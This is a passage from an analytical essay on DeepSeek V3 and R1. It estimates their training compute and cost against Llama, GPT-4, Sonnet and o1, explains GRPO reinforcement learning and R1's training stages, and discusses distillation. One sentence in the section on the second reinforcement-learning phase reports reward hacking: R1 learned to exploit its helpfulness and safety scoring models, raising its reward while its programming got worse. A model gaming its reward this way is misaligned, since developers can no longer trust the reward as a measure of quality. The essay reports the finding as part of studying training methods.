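Erdil, also writing for Epoch AI, judged that DeepSeek was still about six months behind companies like OpenAI and Anthropic in software efficiency. He called this his best guess, and based it on comparing V3, as it stood after pretraining, with those companies' models. Six months of progress is equivalent to having 1.7x as much compute if efficiency improves 3x a year, and 3.2x as much if it improves 10x a year. If he was right, the leading American companies could have trained an equivalent of V3 in December 2024 with between 1.0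 × 10²⁴ and 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴.

DeepSeek could be behind the leaders and still be ahead of the published trend, because that trend comes from models whose training compute outsiders know or can estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped publishing their training compute, so the trend may not reflect their best methods. This makes Erdil's estimate hard to test, and it is why V3 was most often compared with a model from Meta.

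### Llama 3.1 405B

The comparisons below all use the same formula, which is Amodei's rearranged to give a yearly rate:

yearly rate = (C_old / (q × C_V3))^(1/t)

C_old and C_V3 are the compute or cost of the older model and of V3. The quality factor q is 2 if V3 is 2x behind the older model, 1 if they are equally good, and 0.5 if V3 is 2x ahead.

Llama 3.1 405B and V3 were about equally good. They were almost level at predicting text after pretraining, before V3 had any help from R1, so q is close to 1. Meta released Llama in July 2024, five months before V3, and used about 11 times as many GPU-hours. That gives

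11^(12/5) ≈ 316x a year

This can't be the general rate of progress. If it had held since March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, a developer in December 2024 could have matched GPT-4 with about 1/4,000 of V3's compute.

The more likely explanation is that Llama was a poor benchmark for its date. Epoch AI estimated in June 2025 that training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Sixteen months after GPT-4, Meta used nearly twice as many, 3.6 × 10²⁵, to train Llama. Llama was probably the better model, but on any published trend, 16 months of progress should have cut the operations needed for a given level of performance by a factor of four or more.

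*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta used a standard dense design instead of a mixture of experts "to maximize training stability", and kept post-training simple because more complex reinforcement learning tends to be less stable and harder to scale. This caution was sensible for a company about to spend some $62 million on one run, but it means that part of the 11-fold gap comes from Meta's decision not to use mixture of experts, which was already an old technique.

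Based on DeepSeek's own tests, the gap would be only two to three times without the saving from that technique. Over five months, that works out to 5x to 16x a year, a much more ordinary rate, although five months is too short for it to mean much.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, used the same gap in GPU-hours to argue that better algorithms can produce real advances on limited hardware. Josephson is right, but showing that such advances had sped up would require comparing V3 with a model that was efficient when it came out.

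Llama 3 70B, the smaller Meta model that Erdil used for comparison, came out in April 2024, eight months before V3, and took about 1.9 times V3's compute. Ignoring the difference in quality, that is a gain of only 2.6x a year. But V3 was much better. It performed at about the level of Llama 3.1 405B, which took 5.8 times as much compute as Llama 3 70B, with a similar design and a similar amount of text. Adjusting for quality by that factor brings the total gap back to 11x, now over eight months, which is 36x a year.

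Both Llama comparisons rest on essentially the same Meta recipe. Moving its date by three months changes the answer from 316x to 36x.

### GPT-4

GPT-4 makes a better starting point because it was the most capable model of its day and came out 21 months before V3. With six times V3's compute, and no adjustment for quality, the rate is

6.1^(12/21) ≈ 2.8x a year

That almost exactly matches the 3x that researchers had measured for pretraining. It is also a lower bound, since V3 is better than the original GPT-4. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 beat GPT-4o, a later and stronger OpenAI model, on 20 of 22 benchmarks.

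The estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends on how much better V3 was than GPT-4. If OpenAI would have needed three times GPT-4's compute to reach V3's level with its 2022 methods, the rate is about 5x a year. For the rate to be 10x a year, OpenAI would have to have needed about nine times GPT-4's compute, or 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations.

The ability scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks helps us judge whether a factor of nine is plausible. A factor of nine is worth about 0.37 points on that scale, which would place V3 a third of the way from GPT-4 (1.60) to GPT-5 (2.65). V3 was released about three-quarters of the way through the time between those two models, but before most of the gains from reasoning training, which V3 received only indirectly, from R1. It therefore seems possible that V3 was only a third of the way to GPT-5 in ability, so the GPT-4 comparison is compatible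 with algorithmic progress of anything from about 3x to about 10x a year.

The estimate of GPT-4's compute is also uncertain, because OpenAI has never published the figure. If the true number were half or double the estimate, the unadjusted rate would be 1.9x or 4.2x. The dates have a smaller effect. Companies usually finish training a model some months before releasing it. If OpenAI finished GPT-4 half a year earlier and V3's date stayed the same, the rate would drop from 2.8x to 2.2x.

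### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Sonnet is closer to V3 in date and ability than GPT-4 is, but the only public information about its cost is Amodei's phrase. If Sonnet cost $30 million, to take an illustrative figure, it cost 5.4 times as much as V3, or 2.7 times after allowing for V3 being 2x behind. That implies a fall in cost of 2.7x to 3.7x a year over 9 to 12 months, roughly the gap in Amodei's calculation, or 3.3x to 5.5x a year over the 7 to 10 months between the two training runs. Both ranges are close to the fourfold rate Amodei assumed, so his argument works if Sonnet cost $30 million.

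At $20 million, V3 would be behind the trend, as he suspected. At $50 million, which some people would still call a few tens of millions, the rate would be 6x to 13x a year and V3 would be ahead of his trend.

It is also unclear which version of Sonnet Amodei is comparing with V3. The training dates he gives fit the one released in June 2024, but DeepSeek tested V3 against the improved version of October 2024, which presumably had more training. If the October version is the one that was 2x ahead of V3, the June version was less far ahead, and V3's saving over it was larger than Amodei's calculation allows.

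### How the verdict changes

The table collects these results and adds Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model from September 2024 that used about 2.4 times as much compute as V3 and scored somewhat lower on most tests. The last two columns compare each rate with the two most relevant trends from the previous section, 3x a year for pretraining alone and about 10x a year for matching a benchmark score. The Sonnet figures are dollar costs, which also fall as hardware gets cheaper, so the equivalent trends for those rows are about 4x and 13x a year.

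| Older model | Its compute or cost relative to V3's | Quality of V3 | Gap in months | Yearly rate | At the 3x trend | At the 10x trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11x | Equal | 5 | About 316x | Far ahead | Far ahead |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.9x | Equal (ignoring the difference) | 8 | 2.6x | On trend | Behind |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.9x | 5.8x ahead | 8 | 36x | Far ahead | Ahead |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.4x | Equal | 3 | About 31x | Far ahead | Ahead |
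| GPT-4 | 6.1x | Equal (ignoring the difference) | 21 | 2.8x | On trend | Behind |
| GPT-4 | 6.1x | 3x ahead | 21 | 5x | Slightly ahead | Behind |
| GPT-4 | 6.1x | 9x ahead | 21 | 10x | Ahead | On trend |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $20 million | 3.6x | 2x behind | 7–10 | 2.0x–2.7x | Behind | Behind |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $30 million | 5.4x | 2x behind | 7–10 | 3.3x–5.5x | On trend | Behind |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $30 million | 5.4x | Equal | 7–10 | 7.5x–18x | Ahead | On trend |
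| Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $50 million | 9x | 2x behind | 7–10 | 6x–13x | Ahead | On trend or behind |

The rows with short gaps deserve less weight, because the formula raises the ratio to the power 1/t, which magnifies errors when t is small. A twofold error in the older model's compute changes the yearly rate by a factor of 5 for Llama 3.1 405B, 2.3 to 3.3 for Sonnet, and only 1.5 for GPT-4. The three dense models that appear to put V3 ahead of a 10x trend, two from Meta and one from Alibaba, came out three to eight months before it, and their developers had not used the largest publicly available saving.

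In the GPT-4 rows, which are the most reliable, V3 is on or ahead of the 3x trend and on or behind the 10x trend. V3 therefore looks better than the pretraining trend most people had in mind in January 2025, if it is given some credit for its higher quality, and about normal for the rate at which developers were catching up with older models' benchmark scores.

Karpathy's 11x figure is accurate but reflects Meta's choices more than the pace of the field. Amodei's description of V3 as "on-trend" is fair. His further claim that it was "probably not even that" holds only if Sonnet's training cost was low enough, which his readers can't verify.

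### Do the benchmarks flatter V3?

All of the rates depend on how good V3 was, which is the hardest factor to estimate. In DeepSeek's own tests for the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3 beat the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 16 of 22 benchmarks. If those results are taken at face value, there is no quality gap, and the Sonnet comparison at $30 million gives 7.5x to 18x a year. Amodei replied that Sonnet remained well ahead in many internal and external tests. He also said that single numbers on a scaling curve leave out some of what makes a model useful, such as Claude's style of conversation.

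People who tried V3 in its first weeks mostly sided with Amodei on this point. In *DeepSeek v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their reports and concluded that V3 was plausibly at GPT-4o's level but below Sonnet's. One tester ran 10,000 short prompts with instructions such as avoiding certain words or ending in a given format. Sonnet succeeded on 64.9% of them, GPT-4o on 52% and V3 on 51.7%. On another tester's coding benchmark, V3 scored about level with GPT-4o and below Sonnet. A programmer who used V3 for his own work thought Sonnet was smarter, "but not by much", and described a task that V3 completed on its first try after Sonnet had failed.

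V3 came only 22nd on AidanBench, a private benchmark that rewards a model for giving many different coherent answers to the same question. Several users had noticed that DeepSeek's models repeat themselves. Mowshowitz pointed out that this fault could even raise a model's score on ordinary benchmarks, which usually reward one right answer rather than variety.

Each of these reports is weak evidence. Some come from people with a few days' experience, and the instruction-following test ranked Llama 3.3 70B, at 59%, above both GPT-4o and V3. Llama 3.3 70B was trained with far less compute than Llama 3.1 405B, so that test probably measures post-training more than DeepSeek's pretraining advances. Still, the reports agree with one another and with Amodei about the order of the three models.

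If V3 matched GPT-4o's performance, GPT-4o would be the natural benchmark for its training cost. OpenAI released GPT-4o seven months before V3 but has not disclosed what it cost to train, so nobody outside the company can compare the two costs.

This problem affects the Llama comparison least, because that comparison can use models from immediately after pretraining. It hardly affects the GPT-4 comparison, because even V3's critics rated V3 close to GPT-4o. Sceptics of V3's quality therefore have good reason to keep a q of 2 or more in the Sonnet calculation, but little reason to change the GPT-4 result much.

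### Amodei's interests

Amodei had reasons to want V3 to look ordinary. A cheap open model of similar quality threatens Anthropic's prices, and a sudden jump in efficiency by a company short of chips would have been awkward for his case for export controls. He did not give the one number that would let readers check his conclusion.

Some of what he said can be checked or has support elsewhere. He gave no exact price for Sonnet, but his statement that V3 was "on-trend at best", together with his figure of 8x, implies that Sonnet cost at most about $45 million. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* reports that Anthropic later put the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the "tens of millions" too. That makes the figure for 3.5 more credible, but both figures come from Anthropic.

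Epoch AI's researchers, who don't sell a competing model, reached similar conclusions. But they didn't know Sonnet's cost either, and the essay that called V3's efficiency unremarkable relied on a comparison with Llama that doesn't support the claim by itself. The best independent check is a comparison with GPT-4, which doesn't depend on information from Amodei. If V3 was only a little better than GPT-4, the comparison gives a rate consistent with his 4x. If V3 was several times ahead, the rate is higher than his, but by less than talk of a breakthrough implied.

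### One model, one size

V3 is a single data point that attracted attention because it was cheap. Dozens of models came out in 2024, and a few were bound to be more efficient than average for their date. Comparing the most striking one with an average rate makes progress look faster than it is. The published catch-up trends partly share this selection effect because they follow the models that set new records for low compute, so the 10x trend is a better comparison for V3 than a rate for typical models.

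Observers in January 2025 also could not tell from one model whether the trend had sped up. Amodei predicted in ChinaTalk that several developers would soon produce models of V3's quality very cheaply. If they did so on schedule, V3 was a normal step. If several companies instead overtook V3 within months, each by a wide margin, that would point to a real acceleration, and V3 would be an early sign of it.

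V3's results also don't show how DeepSeek's recipe would behave with more compute. V3's training used about a sixth as many operations as GPT-4's and an eleventh as many as Llama 3.1 405B's. A compute multiplier measured at that size may grow, shrink or disappear in a run ten or a hundred times larger, the scale at which the leading developers train. V3 demonstrated catch-up progress at a modest scale, but frontier progress would require the same savings to hold in the largest runs.

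There were some reasons to expect DeepSeek's gains to hold at larger scale. In DeepSeek's tests, the advantage of its mixture-of-experts design over dense models grew with size. The Epoch AI essay on compute spending argued that latent attention, load balancing and shared experts should improve results even at unprecedented scale, unlike distillation, which mostly helps followers match an existing model. Josephson thought the techniques that helped DeepSeek most were the kind that work best with a lot of compute.

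His group's experiments offer limited support for that last point. The researchers tested several older improvements on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, and found that three that help at any size together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. They did not test a mixture of experts because their budget was too small, so the classification of DeepSeek's techniques is based on a reading of the literature.

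DeepSeek's choice of model size is another source of uncertainty, and it could make V3 more impressive. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or 400 per active parameter, compared with about 37 per parameter for Llama 3.1 405B. Developers train small models on a lot of text because small models take less compute to run, but this uses more training compute than is needed to reach the same text-prediction loss. If a larger model trained on less text would have been as good, DeepSeek could have reached V3's ability with fewer training operations. It is unclear how many fewer, because the rule of 20 tokens per parameter may not suit a mixture-of-experts model.

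## How did R1 match OpenAI's o1 so cheaply?

DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with about 5% of the GPU-hours it had used to train V3. R1 scored about as well as the December 2024 version of o1. The scores in the table come from *DeepSeek-R1* and are percentages, except for the rating from Codeforces, a programming contest site that rates competitors much as chess does.

| Benchmark | V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
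| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| Codeforces rating | 1134 | 2061 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 49.6 | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1's largest gains over V3 were in mathematics and contest programming, where a program can check the answers. On SimpleQA, it gained only five points and remained far behind o1. Its gain on SWE-bench was also small, which DeepSeek's researchers attribute to doing little reinforcement learning on software tasks because the tests take a long time to run.

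DeepSeek's researchers had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so they compared R1 with the scores OpenAI had published. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI counted 11 benchmarks with results for both models and found o1 ahead on six. He thought o1 was probably slightly better overall, since companies tend to publish the tests that suit their own models, but that the two were comparable for most uses.

### R1-Zero

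DeepSeek's first step was the trial model R1-Zero. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on human-written examples before they start reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this because its researchers suspected that human solutions would limit the methods the model could discover. They took the pretrained version of V3 and used a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in 2024. Each training step works as follows:

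1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions, 512 in all. A template tells it to put its reasoning first and its final answer after.
2. A program checks the answers. It compares a mathematical result with the known solution, or runs code against a set of test cases. A correct answer earns a reward, and so does keeping to the template.
3. The system compares each answer's reward, r_i, with the others in its group of 16:

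A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

4. Training makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. To keep the model from changing too abruptly, the method caps the effect of any one answer and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. The researchers updated that copy every 400 steps.

If 4 of the 16 answers to a question are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, ignoring the reward for format. Each right answer then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every answer scores 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

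This is one reason the method depends on a good pretrained model. R1-Zero solved 15.6% of AIME problems at the start. At that success rate, 16 attempts at a question will include at least one right answer 93% of the time, compared with 15% of the time at a 1% success rate. Erdil thought most of the difficulty in making the method work was getting a strong, cheap base model such as V3.

GRPO is a cheaper version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual method. PPO trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict the reward from an unfinished answer. This is hard when a model may revise its work several times before finishing. GRPO instead uses the group's average reward. When DeepSeek compared them on a model with 16 billion parameters, PPO did much worse than GRPO at its default setting but almost as well after careful tuning. GRPO's advantage is therefore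 mainly that it needs less memory and fewer trial runs.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the hardest problems in the MATH collection rose from about 55% to 90%. Its answers also grew much longer, although no reward depended on length. Words that signal checking or doubt, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" was rare early on but became frequent after step 8,000.

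The researchers describe this as the model developing its own ways of reasoning, but they had also made changes that helped. At step 8,200 they doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and they attribute a jump in both scores and answer length to that change. They also think V3 had seen many worked solutions during pretraining, because its training text included a lot of mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened abilities that V3 already had in a weak form, and the researchers conclude that pretrained models have substantial untapped potential for reasoning.

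### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English, its reasoning was hard to read, and it followed instructions poorly. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the pretrained V3 and alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The table shows the scores at each stage. IF-Eval tests whether a model obeys instructions about format.

| Model | Training stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | Codeforces rating |
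|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning alone | 77.9 | 46.6 | 1444 |
| R1-Dev1 | Fine-tuning on "cold-start" examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 1534 |
| R1-Dev2 | First RL phase | 74.0 | 72.0 | 1687 |
| R1-Dev3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 1746 |
| R1 | Second RL phase | 79.8 | 83.3 | 2029 |

The cold-start data consisted of a few thousand solutions that R1-Zero wrote and the researchers selected for being correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. Fine-tuning V3 on this data made it much better at following instructions, but it still scored 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME.

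The first RL phase recovered most of that loss. It repeated the R1-Zero method with an extra reward for staying in one language. In a separate test, that reward slightly reduced performance.

DeepSeek then used the improved model to write solutions to many problems and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added some 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned a model on all of them. Sources differ about which model it fine-tuned. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says it was the model from the first RL phase, while *DeepSeek-R1* says it was the original pretrained V3. If the latter is right, the final model learned from the first RL phase only through written examples, about 4.3 billion tokens of them.

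The second RL phase lasted 1,700 steps and covered general tasks as well as checkable problems. A program can't judge whether an essay is helpful, so DeepSeek trained separate models to score helpfulness and safety. It used their scores only in the last 400 steps. When trained on these scores for longer, the model learned to exploit the scoring models, and its reward kept rising while it got worse at programming.

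R1-Zero already had most of R1's mathematical ability, and it outscores R1 on GPQA Diamond (75.8 to 71.5) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1 to 78.8). The later training stages made the model's output readable and the model much better at programming and general requests.

### What the $294,000 covers

DeepSeek gave no training cost for R1 in January 2025. It published one eight months later, in the supplementary information to the Nature version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

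| Stage | Chips and time | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 H800s for about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Writing the fine-tuning examples | Not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 H800s for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Erdil had estimated the cost in January from the details then available. His formula for the main RL phase was

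operations = N × B × G × L × 37 billion × 8

where N is the number of training steps, B the number of questions per step, G the number of answers per question and L the average length of an answer in tokens. He allowed 8 operations for each of V3's 37 billion active parameters instead of the usual 6, because V3's attention step takes more arithmetic when it generates text.

He read N = 8,000 and L = 4,000 from DeepSeek's graphs. DeepSeek had not disclosed B and G, so he borrowed 1,024 and 64 from one of its earlier projects and warned that they were his largest source of uncertainty. The result was 6.1 × 10²³ operations, or about $1 million if chip utilization matched V3's pretraining. He kept $1 million as his estimate for the whole of R1, reasoning that the second RL phase might have doubled the cost but that his guess for B might have been double the true value.

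The real values of B and G were 32 and 16, so each step used 128 times fewer answers than he had assumed. Over 10,400 steps, with the same average length, R1-Zero generated about 21 billion tokens, compared with his estimate of 2.1 trillion. Answers grew longer in the final steps, so 21 billion is probably somewhat low. But even if every answer had reached the maximum length, the total would have been about 210 billion.

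Erdil's cost estimate was much closer than his token count. The $1 million he estimated would buy 500,000 GPU-hours, and R1-Zero took 101,000. He overestimated both the number of tokens and how efficiently the chips would process them, and the two errors partly cancelled. By his formula, 21 billion tokens take about 6 × 10²¹ operations, which over 101,000 GPU-hours is about 17 trillion operations a second for each chip. In V3's pretraining, each chip averaged about 340 trillion. Erdil had thought it unrealistic that reinforcement learning could use chips even five times less efficiently than pretraining, but the gap seems to have been about twentyfold.

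One reason is that the model has to write its answers one token at a time, and the system waits for the slowest answers to finish. Another is that DeepSeek's software moves models in and out of the chips' memory between the writing, scoring and training parts of each round.

Erdil's main conclusion was still correct. R1-Zero's training took about 4% of the GPU-hours of V3's pretraining, and only about 0.2% of the operations. Measured in operations, as training compute usually is, R1 took hardly any more than V3.

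### Why $294,000 is not the price of a model like o1

CTV News carried a Reuters report that DeepSeek had spent $294,000 on training R1, "much lower than figures reported for U.S. rivals". The report compared this with a 2023 statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training foundation models cost "much more" than $100 million. Altman's figure covered all of training, including pretraining, which the $294,000 leaves out. The report also gave R1's total training time as 80 hours, omitting the 198 hours for R1-Zero, which generated the cold-start solutions.

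Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of a Nature news article, summarises the story as a start-up making R1 for $300,000, but explains further down that this was on top of the roughly $6 million spent on the model R1 was built on.

Training V3 and then turning it into R1 took 2.94 million GPU-hours, or about $5.9 million, and that total is the figure to compare with another company's final training run. The $294,000 for the R1 stage is comparable only with what OpenAI spent to turn its own pretrained model into o1, an amount OpenAI has not published.

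Before the disclosure, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had suspected that R1's reinforcement learning used a large amount of compute that DeepSeek was not reporting. The new figures look plausible and, if accurate, account for the compute used in the final runs. At the $1.10 per million tokens DeepSeek charged for V3's output, generating 21 billion tokens would cost about $23,000, far less than the $202,000 reported for R1-Zero. The 4.3 billion tokens of fine-tuning examples would cost about $4,700, so the $10,000 in the table would cover them and about as many discarded tokens.

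The disclosure does not cover the work before those runs. DeepSeek first tested the method on a model with 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips, and does not report how many hours that took. The table also has no separate line for the scoring models. If final runs made up the same share of research compute as at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax (10% to 23%), R1's development would have cost $1.3 million to $3.1 million. A new method may need more experiments than this estimate assumes, so SemiAnalysis could still be right about DeepSeek's RL research, though probably not about R1's final training.

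### The crossover point

In January 2025, Amodei argued that R1 cost little because companies had only recently begun training models to reason by reinforcement learning. Until 2024, they had mostly improved their models by spending more on pretraining, and they were all still spending little on the new method. At that stage, he wrote, spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million brought "huge gains".

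If each tenfold increase in spending brings a similar improvement, going from $0.1 million to $1 million helps about as much as going from $100 million to $1 billion, but costs $0.9 million instead of $900 million. Dozens of companies can afford the smaller step. Amodei called this a "crossover point", when any company with a strong pretrained model could produce a good reasoning model. He expected it to end quickly as the leading companies moved on to spending hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

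He also guessed that making R1 from V3 had been "very cheap", and DeepSeek's figures later supported this. The rest of the industry behaved roughly as he described. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that several laboratories released reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute. It also repeats an unconfirmed account that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

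Quick imitation may also happen because once one laboratory shows that something works, others know it is worth the effort. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, with limited public information about its design. Their version scored 80.3 on a standard test, against AlphaFold 2's 90.2. Both effects probably helped DeepSeek, but R1 alone isn't enough evidence to tell how much each contributed.

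It is less clear whether the window closed as Amodei predicted. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gaps in compute and ability between American and Chinese companies had not changed much so far, though it expected the compute gap to widen soon. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, said the ability gap might already be growing.

### R1's price

R1's price made it look even more efficient than its training cost did. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, about 27 times the $2.19 DeepSeek charged for R1.

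Part of the explanation is that token prices didn't closely follow computing costs, even at DeepSeek. R1 has the same design as V3, so a token takes about the same amount of computation from either model, apart from the extra work of keeping track of longer answers. Yet DeepSeek charged about twice as much for R1's tokens as for V3's.

Erdil thought most of the price gap between R1 and o1 came from profit margins, which he believed were large at OpenAI and very small at DeepSeek. OpenAI had few competitors in reasoning models for four months after the o1 preview, which would have allowed it to charge a high price, while DeepSeek was trying to win users.

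Erdil did not rule out that R1 was also cheaper to run. OpenAI has not disclosed o1's size. If, for illustration, each o1 token took three times as much computation as an R1 token, margins and other costs would still have to explain a ninefold difference in price. The cost of an answer also depends on how many tokens it uses, and Erdil thought R1's reasoning might be somewhat shorter than o1's, but he wasn't sure.

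### Did DeepSeek learn from OpenAI's models?

DeepSeek may also have reduced R1's cost by training it on a competitor's outputs. Scientific American wrote that media reports in January 2025 suggested OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models to train R1. Amodei took no position on such reports and assumed in his essay that DeepSeek had trained its models as it said.

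When Nature's reviewers raised questions about the paper, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3's training data included AI-generated text from the web, some of it answers by OpenAI's models.

Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, said he couldn't be completely sure that R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples. But other labs had since tried DeepSeek's training method, and their results suggested that it worked well enough without those examples. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said DeepSeek's denial was as convincing as any publication could make it.

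Another reason to doubt that DeepSeek copied o1's reasoning is that OpenAI showed users only the final answers, so an ordinary customer could not have collected the reasoning. R1-Zero's training also needed only questions and a way to check the answers.

These points don't rule out all borrowing. DeepSeek has not published its training data. Its reported denial covers reasoning examples, but R1 also learned from about 200,000 examples of other kinds, some reused from V3's training as a chat assistant. Borrowed text in V3's pretraining could also have helped R1, since reinforcement learning builds on what the pretrained model can already do.

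Nobody has measured how much the OpenAI answers on the web helped V3. Meta and Alibaba presumably collected text from many of the same websites, so their models would have had some of the same help. Unless DeepSeek's data contained an unusually large share of these answers, they can't explain much of V3's advantage over Llama 3.1 405B.

In 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI mentions the accusation but doesn't connect it with V3 or R1. The accusation comes from a competitor, and even if true, it would not show that R1 had copied o1.

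Epoch AI also describes attempts to trace a model's training sources from the words it overuses. One interpretation of the results is that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google Gemini's. Epoch AI does not put much weight on this, and notes that people have made similar suggestions about Anthropic using DeepSeek's outputs.

### How much can distillation save?

DeepSeek's own experiments show how much a model can gain from a stronger one. Its researchers fine-tuned smaller models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen family, on the 800,000 examples they had prepared for R1. Epoch AI lists the results for four Qwen models, and the table includes V3 and R1 for comparison.

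| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| V3 | 37 billion | 39.2 | 90.2 | 59.1 |
| Qwen trained on R1's data | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen trained on R1's data | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen trained on R1's data | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen trained on R1's data | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

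The 14-billion-parameter model scores the same as V3 on GPQA Diamond and 30 points higher on AIME. Epoch AI estimates that this kind of training reduced the pretraining compute needed to reach a given GPQA score by a factor of several, and a given MATH score by a factor of hundreds or more.

The fine-tuning took very little compute. DeepSeek went through the 4.3 billion tokens two or three times, which for the 32-billion-parameter model is about 2 × 10²¹ operations, or between 1,300 and 2,000 GPU-hours at the speed of V3's pretraining. R1's own training after V3 took roughly a hundred times as many GPU-hours. *DeepSeek-R1* describes ordinary fine-tuning on written answers, although Epoch AI says the smaller models learned from R1's full probabilities for each token, which normally only a model's owner would have. Outsiders could fine-tune on written answers they had bought. At R1's public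 price, 4.3 billion tokens would cost less than $10,000.

The savings are smaller for abilities that depend on knowledge. The smallest Qwen model gets 84% on MATH but only 34% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would get about 25%. Epoch AI therefore looked at broader sets of tests and found two rough indications of the savings. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models, which seem to be several times smaller than the models they learned from, are only slightly worse on many tests. For example, when people compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, they preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time.

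From this, Epoch AI weakly concludes that distillation can cut the compute a company needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. It also thinks distillation can't fully explain how companies build reasoning models. Models usually need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own to reason well across many kinds of task.

The essay expresses more doubt about the other ways a company with little compute might catch up. It can copy the leaders' ideas, but they can copy its ideas too, more easily if it publishes its methods as DeepSeek does. V3, for example, built on methods that others had published, and DeepSeek then published its own improvements. A company with little compute can also invent better methods, but testing them takes compute, and the leaders have more of it.

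### Catch-up or frontier progress?

R1 caught up to a level of ability that OpenAI had already reached. Amodei thought it essentially replicated o1, and he found it much less interesting than V3 as a piece of engineering.

Some researchers valued DeepSeek's work more highly because of R1-Zero. In the comments on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong post linking to his essay, one reader quotes the team behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, who considered R1-Zero "significantly more important than R1". The reader asks whether the large laboratories already knew that reinforcement learning alone could work so well, or whether Amodei was playing down the result. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI has not published how it trained o1.

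The method was new to researchers outside those laboratories. Sun said in September 2025 that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. Publishing a method can speed up progress across the field even when the model sets no records. Unlike distillation, R1-Zero's method doesn't need a stronger model to learn from, so frontier companies can use it too.

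R1 adds little to V3's evidence about the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI puts R1's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and offers a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, which assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute afterwards. If the guess is right, R1 used a tenth of o1's compute, but nearly all of the difference comes from pretraining. The comparison is therefore mostly between V3 and GPT-4o, and it depends on a number that OpenAI has never disclosed.

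The step from V3 to R1 is better evidence about reasoning training itself. Training operations rose by well under 1%, while the AIME score doubled. A trend based on benchmark scores would record this as a large jump in efficiency. Most of that jump came from the discovery that reasoning training works, which OpenAI announced first. DeepSeek showed that another company could make the same jump quickly and with little extra computation, releasing its R1-Lite preview only about two months after OpenAI's preview of o1.

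## Did US export controls push DeepSeek to be efficient?

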